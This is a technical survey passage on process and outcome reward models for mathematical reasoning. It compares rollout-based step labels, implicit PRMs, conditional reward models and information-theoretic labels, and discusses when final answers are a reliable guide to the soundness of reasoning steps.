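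The soft label estimates the step's value under the completer. It is right on average but noisy, with a standard error of about 0.18 for eight rollouts and a true value of 0.5. The hard label is positive if at least one of N rollouts succeeds. For a step with true value v, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ, the same formula as for a best-of-N prover. A faulty step with a value of 0.125 therefore gets a positive hard label 41 percent of the time with four rollouts and 66 percent with eight. More rollouts make the soft label more accurate but make the hard label more lenient, both towards faulty steps and towards sound steps on hard problems.

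Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use a label that falls between the two. Their starting point is the usual practice of penalising a policy in reinforcement learning for moving far from the model it started as. From that objective they derive the label

(1/η) × log(average of exp(η × R) over the rollouts),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η is a positive number that the developer chooses. Near zero, η gives the soft label, and a very large η gives the hard one. One success in eight gets 0.29 with η = 2 and 0.79 with η = 10. They used 16 rollouts per step and tuned η, settling on 2 for rollouts from one completer and 10 for rollouts from another. In best-of-N, their labels improved accuracy over earlier PRMs by about 1 percent on GSM8K and 2 to 3 percent on MATH.

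### Math-Shepherd's results and its label check

Wang and colleagues sampled solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and kept about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH after removing duplicates. The completer, LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels because an ordinary language model can learn them as a choice between two words. They report that using soft labels made no substantial difference to the PRM.

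They compared this PRM with an ORM at choosing the best of 256 solutions, and also with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The PRM scored each solution by its lowest step score. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Policy | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 / 39.4 | 91.8 / 40.4 | 93.2 / 44.5 |
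| LLemma-34B | 82.6 / 44.2 | 90.0 / 43.7 | 90.9 / 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 / 45.4 | 92.6 / 45.3 | 93.3 / 47.0 |

The advantage over the ORM was about one point on GSM8K and two to four on MATH500. A PRM trained on PRM800K did worse on MATH than one trained on the automatic labels. Wang and colleagues don't present this as proof that the automatic labels were better. Their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K consists of GPT-4's solutions, which differed from the ones the models in their tests wrote.

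Wang and colleagues also used the PRM in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The ORM gave one reward at the end of the solution, and the PRM gave one after each step. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 77.9 percent to 81.8 with the ORM and 84.1 with the PRM. On MATH it rose from 28.6 percent to 31.3 with the ORM and 33.0 with the PRM. LLaMA2-7B also gained more with the PRM than with the ORM. After this training, the PRM was less useful for ranking the improved policy's solutions. On MATH500 it picked a correct answer 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for a simple majority vote, although it had beaten the vote by about two points before the training. Wang and colleagues concluded that the PRM was too weak for the stronger policy.

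These were strong results for open models in 2023, but they all measure final-answer accuracy. To check the steps directly, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared them with the automatic labels. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 percent of the time. Labels from two older methods, which matched steps against reference solutions, agreed 61 to 76 percent of the time. With more than four rollouts, the hard labels became less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspected false positives, as the formula above would suggest. The soft labels moved steadily closer to the human ones with more rollouts.

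The 86 percent figure is often the only evidence readers have of how good rollout labels are, but it has several limits. With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. The problems were at school level, where a competent completer usually succeeds from a sound prefix. The completer in the check was also ten times the size of the one that labelled the training data, and it wrote four rollouts instead of eight. It had also trained on an enlarged version of the GSM8K training set, the source of the 160 steps. When Wang and colleagues removed the tested questions from a completer's training data, its labels became markedly worse. They concluded that completers work better on questions they have already learned, so labels for new problems may be less accurate.

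Rollouts also take a lot of computing. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) count 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution, eight per step, whereas an ORM needs only the solution itself. Rollouts from late steps are short, so the 80 rollouts take less computing than 80 full solutions. Collecting the data and training the model took 38.8 times as many arithmetic operations for Math-Shepherd as for an ORM.

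### Using fewer rollouts

If a solution ends in a wrong answer, a developer may only need to know where it first went wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that place by binary search. The completer writes rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the search treats the first half as sound and moves to the middle of the second half. If they all fail, it looks for the error in the first half. Each test halves the text left to search, so a ten-step solution needs tests at no more than four places. With eight rollouts per test, that is at most 32 rollouts, compared with 80 for testing every step.

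The search assumes that rollouts succeed from every prefix before the error and fail from every prefix after it. In the milk example, it would test the second line, find seven successes and move on to the third. One success there would count as a pass, so the search would place the error in the final multiplication. If all eight rollouts happened to fail from a correct prefix, the search would instead look for the error in the earlier steps and never return to the later ones.

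Another way to reduce computation is to vary the number of rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this with *adaptive Monte Carlo search* (AMCS), which begins with six rollouts from each prefix. It sorts these into three groups by length and by the probability the completer assigned to its own text, then calculates a confidence interval for the success rate in each group. The completer writes more rollouts for the most uncertain group until the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. Prefixes with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. Earlier methods used 16 for every step.

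This is a sensible way to estimate value, because a success rate near one half is the hardest to estimate precisely. It works less well for finding sound steps on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from such a step only one time in ten, there is almost a one-in-two chance that seven rollouts in a row will all fail, and stopping early would then label the step zero.

Ma and colleagues report that a PRM trained on their data beat several others at guiding policies. Their MATH500 scores are hard to interpret because they say they generated the training data from MATH500 and GSM8K problems. The gains were smaller on two olympiad-level sets. With best-of-four selection, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 13.9 percent on OlympiadBench and 13.2 percent on Omni-MATH using their PRM, compared with 12.3 and 12.8 percent using a PRM trained on PRM800K.

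### Calculating step scores from two language models

Yuan and colleagues avoid rollouts altogether. Their *implicit PRM* trains only on whole solutions, like an ORM, but a particular formula for the reward allows them to split it into step scores afterwards. The formula uses two language models, which usually start as identical copies. One is the reference model π_ref, which stays fixed, and the other is π_θ, which training changes. The reward for a whole solution y is

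r(y) = β × log[π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that a model assigns to the text of the solution and β is a positive constant. The reward is positive when π_θ finds the solution more probable than π_ref does. Training can use the same loss as an ordinary ORM, after a logistic function has turned r(y) into a probability that the answer is correct. It teaches π_θ to raise the probability of solutions with correct final answers and lower that of the others.

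A language model writes text from left to right, so the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β × log[π_θ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)].

Here yₜ is step t and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Each term in the sum is the score of one step. If π_θ gives a step a probability of 0.02 and π_ref gives it 0.01, the step scores β log 2. Computing this score doesn't require labeling the step or generating continuations from it.

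What justifies calling these terms process rewards? Let qₜ be the sum of the first t terms. Yuan and colleagues prove that

qₜ = β × log(average of exp(r(y)/β)),

where the average runs over all the ways in which π_ref might finish the solution from step t. The running total is therefore a kind of expected final reward, like a value, and each step's score is the change in it, like progress. It is the same exponential average as in the entropy-regularised label, with 1/β in place of η.

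The proof is short. By the definition of the reward, exp(r(y)/β) is π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). Split this ratio into a part for the first t steps and a part for the remaining text, which we can call c:

π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) = [π_θ(first t steps) / π_ref(first t steps)] × [π_θ(c) / π_ref(c)].

Both probabilities of c are conditional on the first t steps. The left-hand factor on that side is the same for every ending, so only the right-hand factor needs averaging. Since π_ref writes the endings, its average is

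Σ π_ref(c) × [π_θ(c) / π_ref(c)] = Σ π_θ(c) = 1,

because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to one. What remains is the ratio for the first t steps, and β times its logarithm is qₜ.

Nothing in this argument mentions mathematics, correct answers or training. Suppose that only two endings are possible, one reaching 616 and one reaching 784, and that π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5. A well-trained π_θ might give them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios are then 1.8 and 0.2, and their average under π_ref is 1. Now train π_θ on reversed labels, so that it gives 0.1 to the correct ending and 0.9 to the wrong one. The ratios swap places and the average is still 1. The identity would hold just as well for a π_θ that someone had trained to prefer solutions mentioning cows. (The only condition is that π_ref gives some probability to everything π_θ might write.)

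The theorem therefore guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the *learned* reward for whole solutions. Whether that reward predicts correct answers has to be tested. Even if it did so perfectly, qₜ would be similar to value, which can be high after an unsound step. Yuan and colleagues also prove that qₜ lies between the average and the maximum of the final reward, and suggest that it might avoid the errors of both soft and hard labels. But those bounds also apply to the learned reward, whereas the entropy-regularised method averages actual checks of final answers.

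Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 over three policies and three values of N. The best implicit PRM, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, reached 50.4 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same data. Extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, although they warn that noisy labels or a poor choice of algorithm could explain this. They also tried the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a reward model without any reward training, scoring steps by the probability it assigned them, and it reached 45.8 percent. The policies averaged about 39 percent without any selection, so a model that had not been trained on these answer labels achieved more than half of the implicit PRM's gain.

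The method is still attractive because it takes few resources to train, and a developer can keep updating the model during reinforcement learning using only answer checks. However, it seems weaker at locating errors. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, EurusPRM, a released implicit PRM, averages about 31 on ProcessBench, while the model trained on human labels averages 56.5.

### Conditional rewards and answer probabilities

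Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that earlier PRMs either score steps in isolation or fail to connect them properly to the result. Their *conditional reward model* predicts a number h(t) for each step: the probability that the solution enters a "wrong state" at step t, given that it hasn't done so before. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The probability of getting through the first t steps safely is then

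S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step and S(T) is the predicted probability of a correct final answer. If the four lines of the failed milk solution have h values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.70 and 0.10, then S falls from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.29 and 0.26, and the third line gets by far the largest penalty.

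For solutions with correct answers, training raises S(T), which treats every step as safe, just as outcome copying does. For solutions with wrong answers, it lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the wrong state began at one particular step. That step comes from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, so the method makes better use of rollouts but still needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested how much it depends on these labels. With no first-error labels, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0 percent at N = 8 to 38.2 percent at N = 128. With all the labels, it rose from 53.0 to 56.6 percent over the same range. With a tenth of the labels, accuracy at N = 128 was 47.6 percent. Linking the steps to the outcome by probability theory was not enough on its own to locate the errors.

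In reinforcement learning without an answer check, policies trained against an ordinary PRM learned to repeat themselves and lost accuracy, while the conditional model's rewards remained stable. The policy trained with the conditional model reached 77.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.6 percent for the ordinary PRM and 76.2 percent for training on answer checks alone. Zhang and colleagues also retrained an implicit PRM, which did badly in beam search, where a reward model has to score unfinished solutions. At the largest search size on MATH500, it reached 52.6 percent with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, below even a plain ORM at 60.7 percent. This version was trained by researchers proposing a competing method, but its results are consistent with the concern that dividing up the outcome reward consistently may not produce informative step scores.

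The conditional model's formula only allows S(t) to fall, so a step can never earn credit for improving the policy's chances. The model has to treat a slip that is later corrected as though the solution had never gone wrong. This is reasonable for predicting final answers, but it hides a step that a human grader would mark as wrong.

Lee and colleagues' rollout-free label, *contrastive mutual information*, is

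[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers B of [log p(B | q, s) − log p(B | q)],

where q is the problem, s is the step, A is the reference answer and p is the model's probability for an answer. Suppose that a line of the milk solution raises the probability of 616 from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the probability of each wrong answer. The label is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Calculating it requires only reading the text and not writing any. They take four wrong answers from the model itself, or alter the correct answer if the model makes no mistakes, and average the result over four wordings of the prompt.

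The part of the formula about wrong answers is essential. When Lee and colleagues kept only the part about the correct answer, the trained PRM ranked sound steps above faulty ones less often than chance (an AUC of 0.419, where 0.5 is guessing). The complete formula gave 0.765, about the same as the 0.759 from eight rollouts per step, while taking 16 percent of the time and generating 2 percent of the tokens. On ProcessBench, the average rose from 27.7 with rollout labels to 34.6 with the formula's labels. Those labels were noisy for the first steps of a solution, before the model can predict the answer well, and using rollouts for the opening step raised the average to 36.8. All of these PRMs remain poor at finding errors, and a step that only stated the right answer would probably get an excellent label.

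### The methods compared

All the methods below need solutions and reference answers. The rollout counts are for a ten-step solution, with eight rollouts per tested prefix unless the table gives another number.

| Method | What else it needs | What the step score estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copying | Nothing | Value under the policy that wrote the solutions | One answer check per solution |
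| FreePRM | A buffer state and extra weight on the last step | The copied outcome, with room for doubt | One answer check per solution |
| Soft rollout labels | A completer | Value under the completer | 80 rollouts |
| Hard rollout labels | A completer | Whether the completer succeeds at least once in N attempts | 80 rollouts |
| Entropy-regularised labels | A completer and a choice of η | A mixture of average and best-case success | 160 rollouts, at 16 per step |
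| OmegaPRM's binary search | A completer and a wrong final answer | Where the completer stops succeeding | Up to 32 rollouts |
| AMCS | A completer | Value under the completer | 6 to 32 rollouts per step |
| Implicit PRM | A trained model and usually a reference model | Change in a learned outcome reward | ORM training, but usually two models to run when scoring |
| Conditional reward model | First-error labels from rollouts | Chance that the step puts the right answer out of reach | The rollouts behind those labels |
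| Contrastive mutual information | Some wrong answers and a model's answer probabilities | Shift towards the right answer and away from wrong ones | About 2 percent of the tokens for soft rollout labels |

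## When the final answer is a good guide to the steps in mathematics

A reward model can learn about steps from final answers only if sound reasoning and right answers tend to go together. On school word problems, this link is so strong that one outcome-trained model's scores matched human judgements of the steps more often than they matched the answer labels it was trained on. On harder problems, models trained on step labels have done clearly better than outcome-trained ones. Whether answers are a good enough guide depends on the problems, the policy and the reward model.

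### A reward model that agreed with the step labels

Uesato and colleagues worked only with GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained their ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, giving every step the solution's final-answer label. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the ORM's predictions matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77 percent of the time.

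Outcome copying should produce part of this gap. A model that has learned how often solutions succeed after a common correct opening will probably score that opening above 0.5, even in a solution that fails. That score matches the human label rather than the answer label, but the model can produce it without being able to judge whether steps are sound.

The last step is a stricter test, because the two labels differ there only when a solution has the right answer but faulty reasoning. The ORM agreed more with the human labels on the last step too, so it must have rejected more than half of those solutions, even though they would have counted as correct under its training labels. But most of the annotated problems were ones the policy tended to get wrong, and a model that simply gave low scores to solutions of hard problems would also have rejected many of those with faulty reasoning.

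Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognize correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing. Their evidence is *trace error*, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They compare majority voting, which takes a random solution with the most common answer, with an ORM method that picks the answer with the highest total score and then the highest-scoring solution with that answer. For a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions, trace error was 11.4 percent with voting and 4.4 percent with the ORM. An ORM that scored solutions only by their final answers could hardly have reduced trace error that much.

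### Trace error after different kinds of training

The researchers also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Their method, *expert iteration*, repeatedly samples many solutions and fine-tunes the policy on a selection of them. Final-answer training selected solutions with the right answer, and ORM training selected the solution with the highest ORM score. In PRM training, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest.

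The table gives the results in percent. Two people rated the solutions. The lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters saw one, and the upper end counts it if either did.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
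| Final answers | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Policies trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right as policies trained on human-written solutions, but with more faulty reasoning. Training on the ORM's scores instead of the final answers cut trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, close to the 3.8 percent of the policy trained with the PRM. The near-tie in answer accuracy may not be general. With a small model on the same problems, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports 63.73 percent accuracy from step rewards and 53.75 percent from answer rewards.

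The 3.8 percent figure can't be compared directly with the other two, because that policy had first learned from human-written solutions, while the others had seen only five worked examples in a prompt. The ORM-trained policy that also started from human-written solutions reached 3.4 percent. The two reward models were also closely related. With only 1,560 annotated solutions, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and trained it at a low learning rate. Their results therefore show that a small amount of human step labelling added little to an ORM, but not that the two kinds of supervision are equivalent.

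The samples were also small, at 200 correct-answer solutions per policy, so the difference between 5.5 and 3.8 percent is about three solutions. The fall from 12.4 to 5.5 percent depends on how disagreements between raters are counted. Trace error fell from 22.8 to 8.4 percent if one rater's objection was enough to count a solution as flawed, but rose from 2.1 to 2.6 percent if both had to object. The benefit of choosing solutions with the ORM is better supported, because for the policy trained on human-written solutions, trace error was much lower with the ORM than with voting under both counting rules.

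The examples in the paper show why raters might disagree. Of five randomly chosen solutions with a reported trace error, the researchers considered one correct, because the annotator had objected only to a blank line. Another, for a problem about a leaking boat, was clearly wrong. It multiplied 80 by 0.2 to get 1.6 litres, repeated that figure in the next line, and then gave the correct final answer of 16.

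Uesato and colleagues warned that the ORM's agreement with the step labels might be specific to this kind of problem. The agreement might depend on how much harder the answer is to compute without the written reasoning than with it, and on false-positive solutions being rare.

### Harder problems and more step labels

Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM) on MATH, building both from GPT-4. Their policy generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

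"Let's Verify Step by Step" found a similar gap on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the PRM got 72.9 percent right, the ORM 63.8 and majority voting 61.3. On the calculus questions, the ORM got 68.9 percent right, well below the 80.0 percent for majority voting.

These results don't isolate the kind of supervision, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computation. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways, with the large PRM standing in for human annotators. Here is how the three would label some solutions to the milk problem if the large PRM made no mistakes:

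| Solution | Answer check | Large PRM's verdict on the whole solution | Large PRM's step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ends at 616 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Errors in lines 2 and 3 cancel, ends at 616 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Error in line 3, ends at 784 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The whole-solution verdict was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step. It was negative for the solution with cancelling errors, which the answer check marked correct, so comparing models trained on these two kinds of label measures the harm done by false positives. The step labels stopped at the first error, so they added only the location of that error to the whole-solution verdict. Comparing models trained on the step labels with models trained on the verdict therefore measures the harm done by imprecise credit.

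The experiment showed both kinds of harm. When the small reward models were used to choose among 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, and training on whole-solution verdicts worked noticeably better than training on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues scored all of these models by final answers, so in this experiment answer checks were the worst of the three training signals even for finding right answers.

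Which comparison matters more depends on what one means by outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues preferred the whole-solution verdict as the baseline because they thought MATH was unusually prone to false positives. For outcome-derived step labels, the answer check is the relevant baseline because the labelling methods use it. Both comparisons are limited because the labels came from a PRM rather than from people. The large PRM missed some subtle errors, and its judgements may be easier for a small language model to imitate than a person's.

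Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. An ORM must infer where a wrong solution went wrong, and on hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere. If 95 percent of the solutions to a problem fail, a label marking one as failed provides only 0.07 bits of information, while the position of the first error among ten steps can provide up to 3.3 bits.

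Lightman and colleagues attribute their conflict with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In their controlled experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when the amounts were equal. Uesato and colleagues had compared 1,560 step-annotated solutions with roughly 680,000 that had answer labels. The explanation is consistent with those numbers, although the two groups also used different problems and base models. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the conflict, because Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM outperformed the ORM on both easy and hard MATH problems. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy even fell slightly when it had more solutions to choose from, a decline Cobbe and colleagues had also seen with their verifier.

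### Four conditions

These experiments suggest four conditions under which final answers are a good stand-in for judgements of the steps. They can fail separately.

Unsound reasoning must rarely reach the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, base a theorem on a weak form of this condition. Let *p* be the share of a policy's solutions that are sound, α the probability that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the same probability for an unsound one. They assume only that α > β. Under GRPO with an answer-only reward, the mean reward is

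μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β,

and with σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average weights in a large group are

sound solutions: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

unsound solutions: (β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ.

The average weight is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning, so training makes sound reasoning more likely on average. With *p* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these weights are about +1.00 and −0.43.

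The averages don't show that false positives, which are unsound solutions with the right answer, get the same weight in this example (+1.20) as sound solutions with the right answer. Of every 100 solutions, 27 are sound and right and 14 are unsound and right, so 14 of the 41 right-answer solutions are unsound, a trace error of 34 percent. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every right-answer solution by the same factor. The share of sound solutions then rises from 30 percent towards 66 percent, but trace error stays at 34 percent however long training lasts.

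A real policy generalises from one solution to another, so its trace error could rise or fall. Uesato and colleagues found that trace error changed little when they added final-answer training to a policy that had learned from human-written solutions. Final-answer error fell from 22.3 to 20.2 percent, while trace error went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, a difference well within the noise. Wen and colleagues measured whether at least one of K solutions has both the right answer and sound reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter policy trained on answers beat its base model for every K up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. Their result is good evidence that answer rewards make sound solutions easier to find, but a policy can improve by this measure even if its right answers are no more likely to come from sound reasoning.

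The final answer is a poor guide to the steps when an unjustified shortcut works reliably. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest value of x + y when x and y are positive and xy = 100. A solution that assumes x = y gets 20, which is correct. The assumption holds for many symmetric problems of this kind, so a policy trained on answer checks would learn to make it without justifying it.

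Answers must also be hard to guess. GSM8K's integer answers usually are, but some competition problems have only a few possible answers, and yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions have even fewer. One of the MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues reproduce asks for a positive odd number *t*, less than 23, for which *t*(*t* + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. Only eleven odd numbers lie in that range, so a random guess is right 9 percent of the time, more often than their GPT-4 policy, which was right 5.8 percent of the time. If 5 percent of a policy's solutions to such a problem were sound and the rest ended in random guesses, guesses would make up more than six in ten of its right answers.

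When step labels come from rollouts, the model that completes them must be good enough to finish from a sound prefix. Lightman and colleagues' policy, for example, correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° only 0.1 percent of the time. The problem takes a series of trigonometric identities that are hard to choose in advance. Their PRM, trained on human labels, recognised a valid solution when one appeared. If the same policy had written eight rollouts after a sound but routine first line, there would have been about a 0.8 percent chance of any succeeding, so the line would almost certainly have been labelled as bad.

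More rollouts don't necessarily help, because a model's attempts can resemble each other. Uesato and colleagues saw this in preliminary work in which the policy chose each step from 96 candidates. In the failures they inspected, a valid next step often existed but was not among the candidates, and many times all 96 made the same mistake. If a completer repeated mistakes this way, its rollouts would consistently fail and a valid prefix would be labelled wrong.

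Finally, judging whether the steps are sound must be easier to learn than finding the answer. This requirement follows from Uesato and colleagues' explanation. A reward model learns whatever predicts its labels most easily, and checking the steps is only one way to predict whether an answer is right. If the reward model can solve the problem itself, it can compare answers and ignore the reasoning. A model from 2022 might not have been able to solve the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, but a current one would easily get the answer, 616. So as reward models improve, the condition can fail on the same problems where Uesato and colleagues found it to hold.

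### Step judgements from answer labels alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests this last condition directly, with better results than one might expect. It trains a reward model that reads a problem and a solution, reasons about the solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The model earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns this reward into a weight and applies it to everything the model wrote, including the step labels, which are never checked.

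A model that finds the real error in a solution should be more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training should reinforce careful checking. Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, each with only an answer label. The table gives average ProcessBench scores for models built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model with an ordinary "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length.

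| Reward model | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM (Instruct) | 197,000 answer labels | 41.5 |
| PRM trained on rollout labels (Instruct) | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Instruct, prompted to judge | None | 63.8 |
| Instruct, after outcome-only training | 3,200 answer labels | 77.7 |
| Thinking, prompted to judge | None | 60.3 |
| Thinking, after outcome-only training | 3,200 answer labels | 85.2 |

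AutoPSV, an older method that also learns step scores from answer labels, reached 45.3 on the same base model with 197,000 solutions. The 85.2 also exceeds the 79.4 and 79.3 that Fan and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as prompted judges, though OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. So a model can learn to locate errors well from labels that don't mark individual steps.

The models had most of that checking ability before any reward training, when both versions scored above 60, and the answer labels strengthened it. The ability depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model output labels without reasoning first, it started at 47.5 and gained 0.7 points, compared with a gain of 13.9 points when it reasoned first.

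The model trained as a judge gained almost 14 points on ProcessBench, and little of that gain can have come from becoming better at solving problems and so comparing answers more accurately. Its score on AIME, a 2026 competition, stayed at 53.3 percent. The researchers also trained the same Instruct model to solve mathematics problems instead of judging solutions. This raised its AIME score from 53.3 to 55.8 percent, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

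People also checked the trained Instruct model's judgements of 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38 of those, or 63 percent of all 60. The training helped much less with choosing answers, where the Thinking version rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 percent in best-of-8 selection.

Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work. Let D be whether the final answer is correct, Y the true step labels, R the model's internal state after reading the solution but before thinking, and Z its written thought. If the model mispredicts the outcome with probability P, then

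I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the amount of information the thought adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is before the model generates the thought, h(P) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability P, and H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome remains given every step label. The idea of the proof is that a thought that allows accurate predictions must contain information about the outcome, and if the step labels nearly determine the outcome, most of that information is also about the steps.

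Suppose that the outcome is a toss-up before thinking (1 bit), the model errs 5 percent of the time (0.29 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of doubt about the outcome. The thought must then contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If a first look at the solution leaves only 0.3 bits of doubt about the outcome, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. In that case, soundness is no longer easier to learn than the answer. The doubt left by the step labels grows when answers are easy to guess or unsound steps often succeed.

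The bound is weaker than it looks, however, because a thought can satisfy it without locating an error. A thought containing only the correct verdict, "this answer is wrong", would be enough, since knowing that a solution fails gives some information about its steps. The case that the thoughts really check the steps therefore rests on the experiments.

The same training failed with the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which quickly became better at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek R1 improved on both. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model had found a shortcut for predicting outcomes. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses grow shorter, which a developer can detect without step labels.

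The gains were also smaller for *agents*, models that carry out tasks using tools. The share of cases in which the judge found the first bad step rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, though it fell for one model on one set of tasks. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly at fault. Outcomes are less informative about steps in such tasks, even when the judge reasons well.

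### What a theorem about equal returns leaves open

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This is their main theorem, and it is separate from their result about advantages as rewards. They conclude that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from the information in the labels.

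The procedure behind the theorem is simple. Start with N recorded solutions, each with only a total reward R. Then look for a function *r* that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ (*r*(step 1) + *r*(step 2) + … + *r*(step H) − R)²

over all the solutions, where H is the number of steps. The fitted function can then take the place of the missing step rewards. Jia and colleagues show that when it is used to predict the average total reward of some other policy π, the error is at most of the order of

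H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N).

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π takes a step in a given situation and how often the policy that generated the data takes it. Doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as much data for the same accuracy, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth.

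Jia and colleagues prove that outcome-only learning depends on C, whereas researchers had expected it to depend on how many times more often π completes a whole correct sequence than the recorded policy does. These two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a task has ten decisions, and the recorded policy chooses correctly half the time while π always does. If each decision is independent of the earlier ones, π makes any particular correct choice only twice as often, so C = 2, but it completes the whole correct sequence 1,024 times as often.

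The guarantee requires that the total be the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward function be among the candidates, and that data collected in advance cover the steps the new policy takes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data as they go. It presents an efficient algorithm for many such problems, but also a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more samples than step feedback as the number of features in the reward grows.

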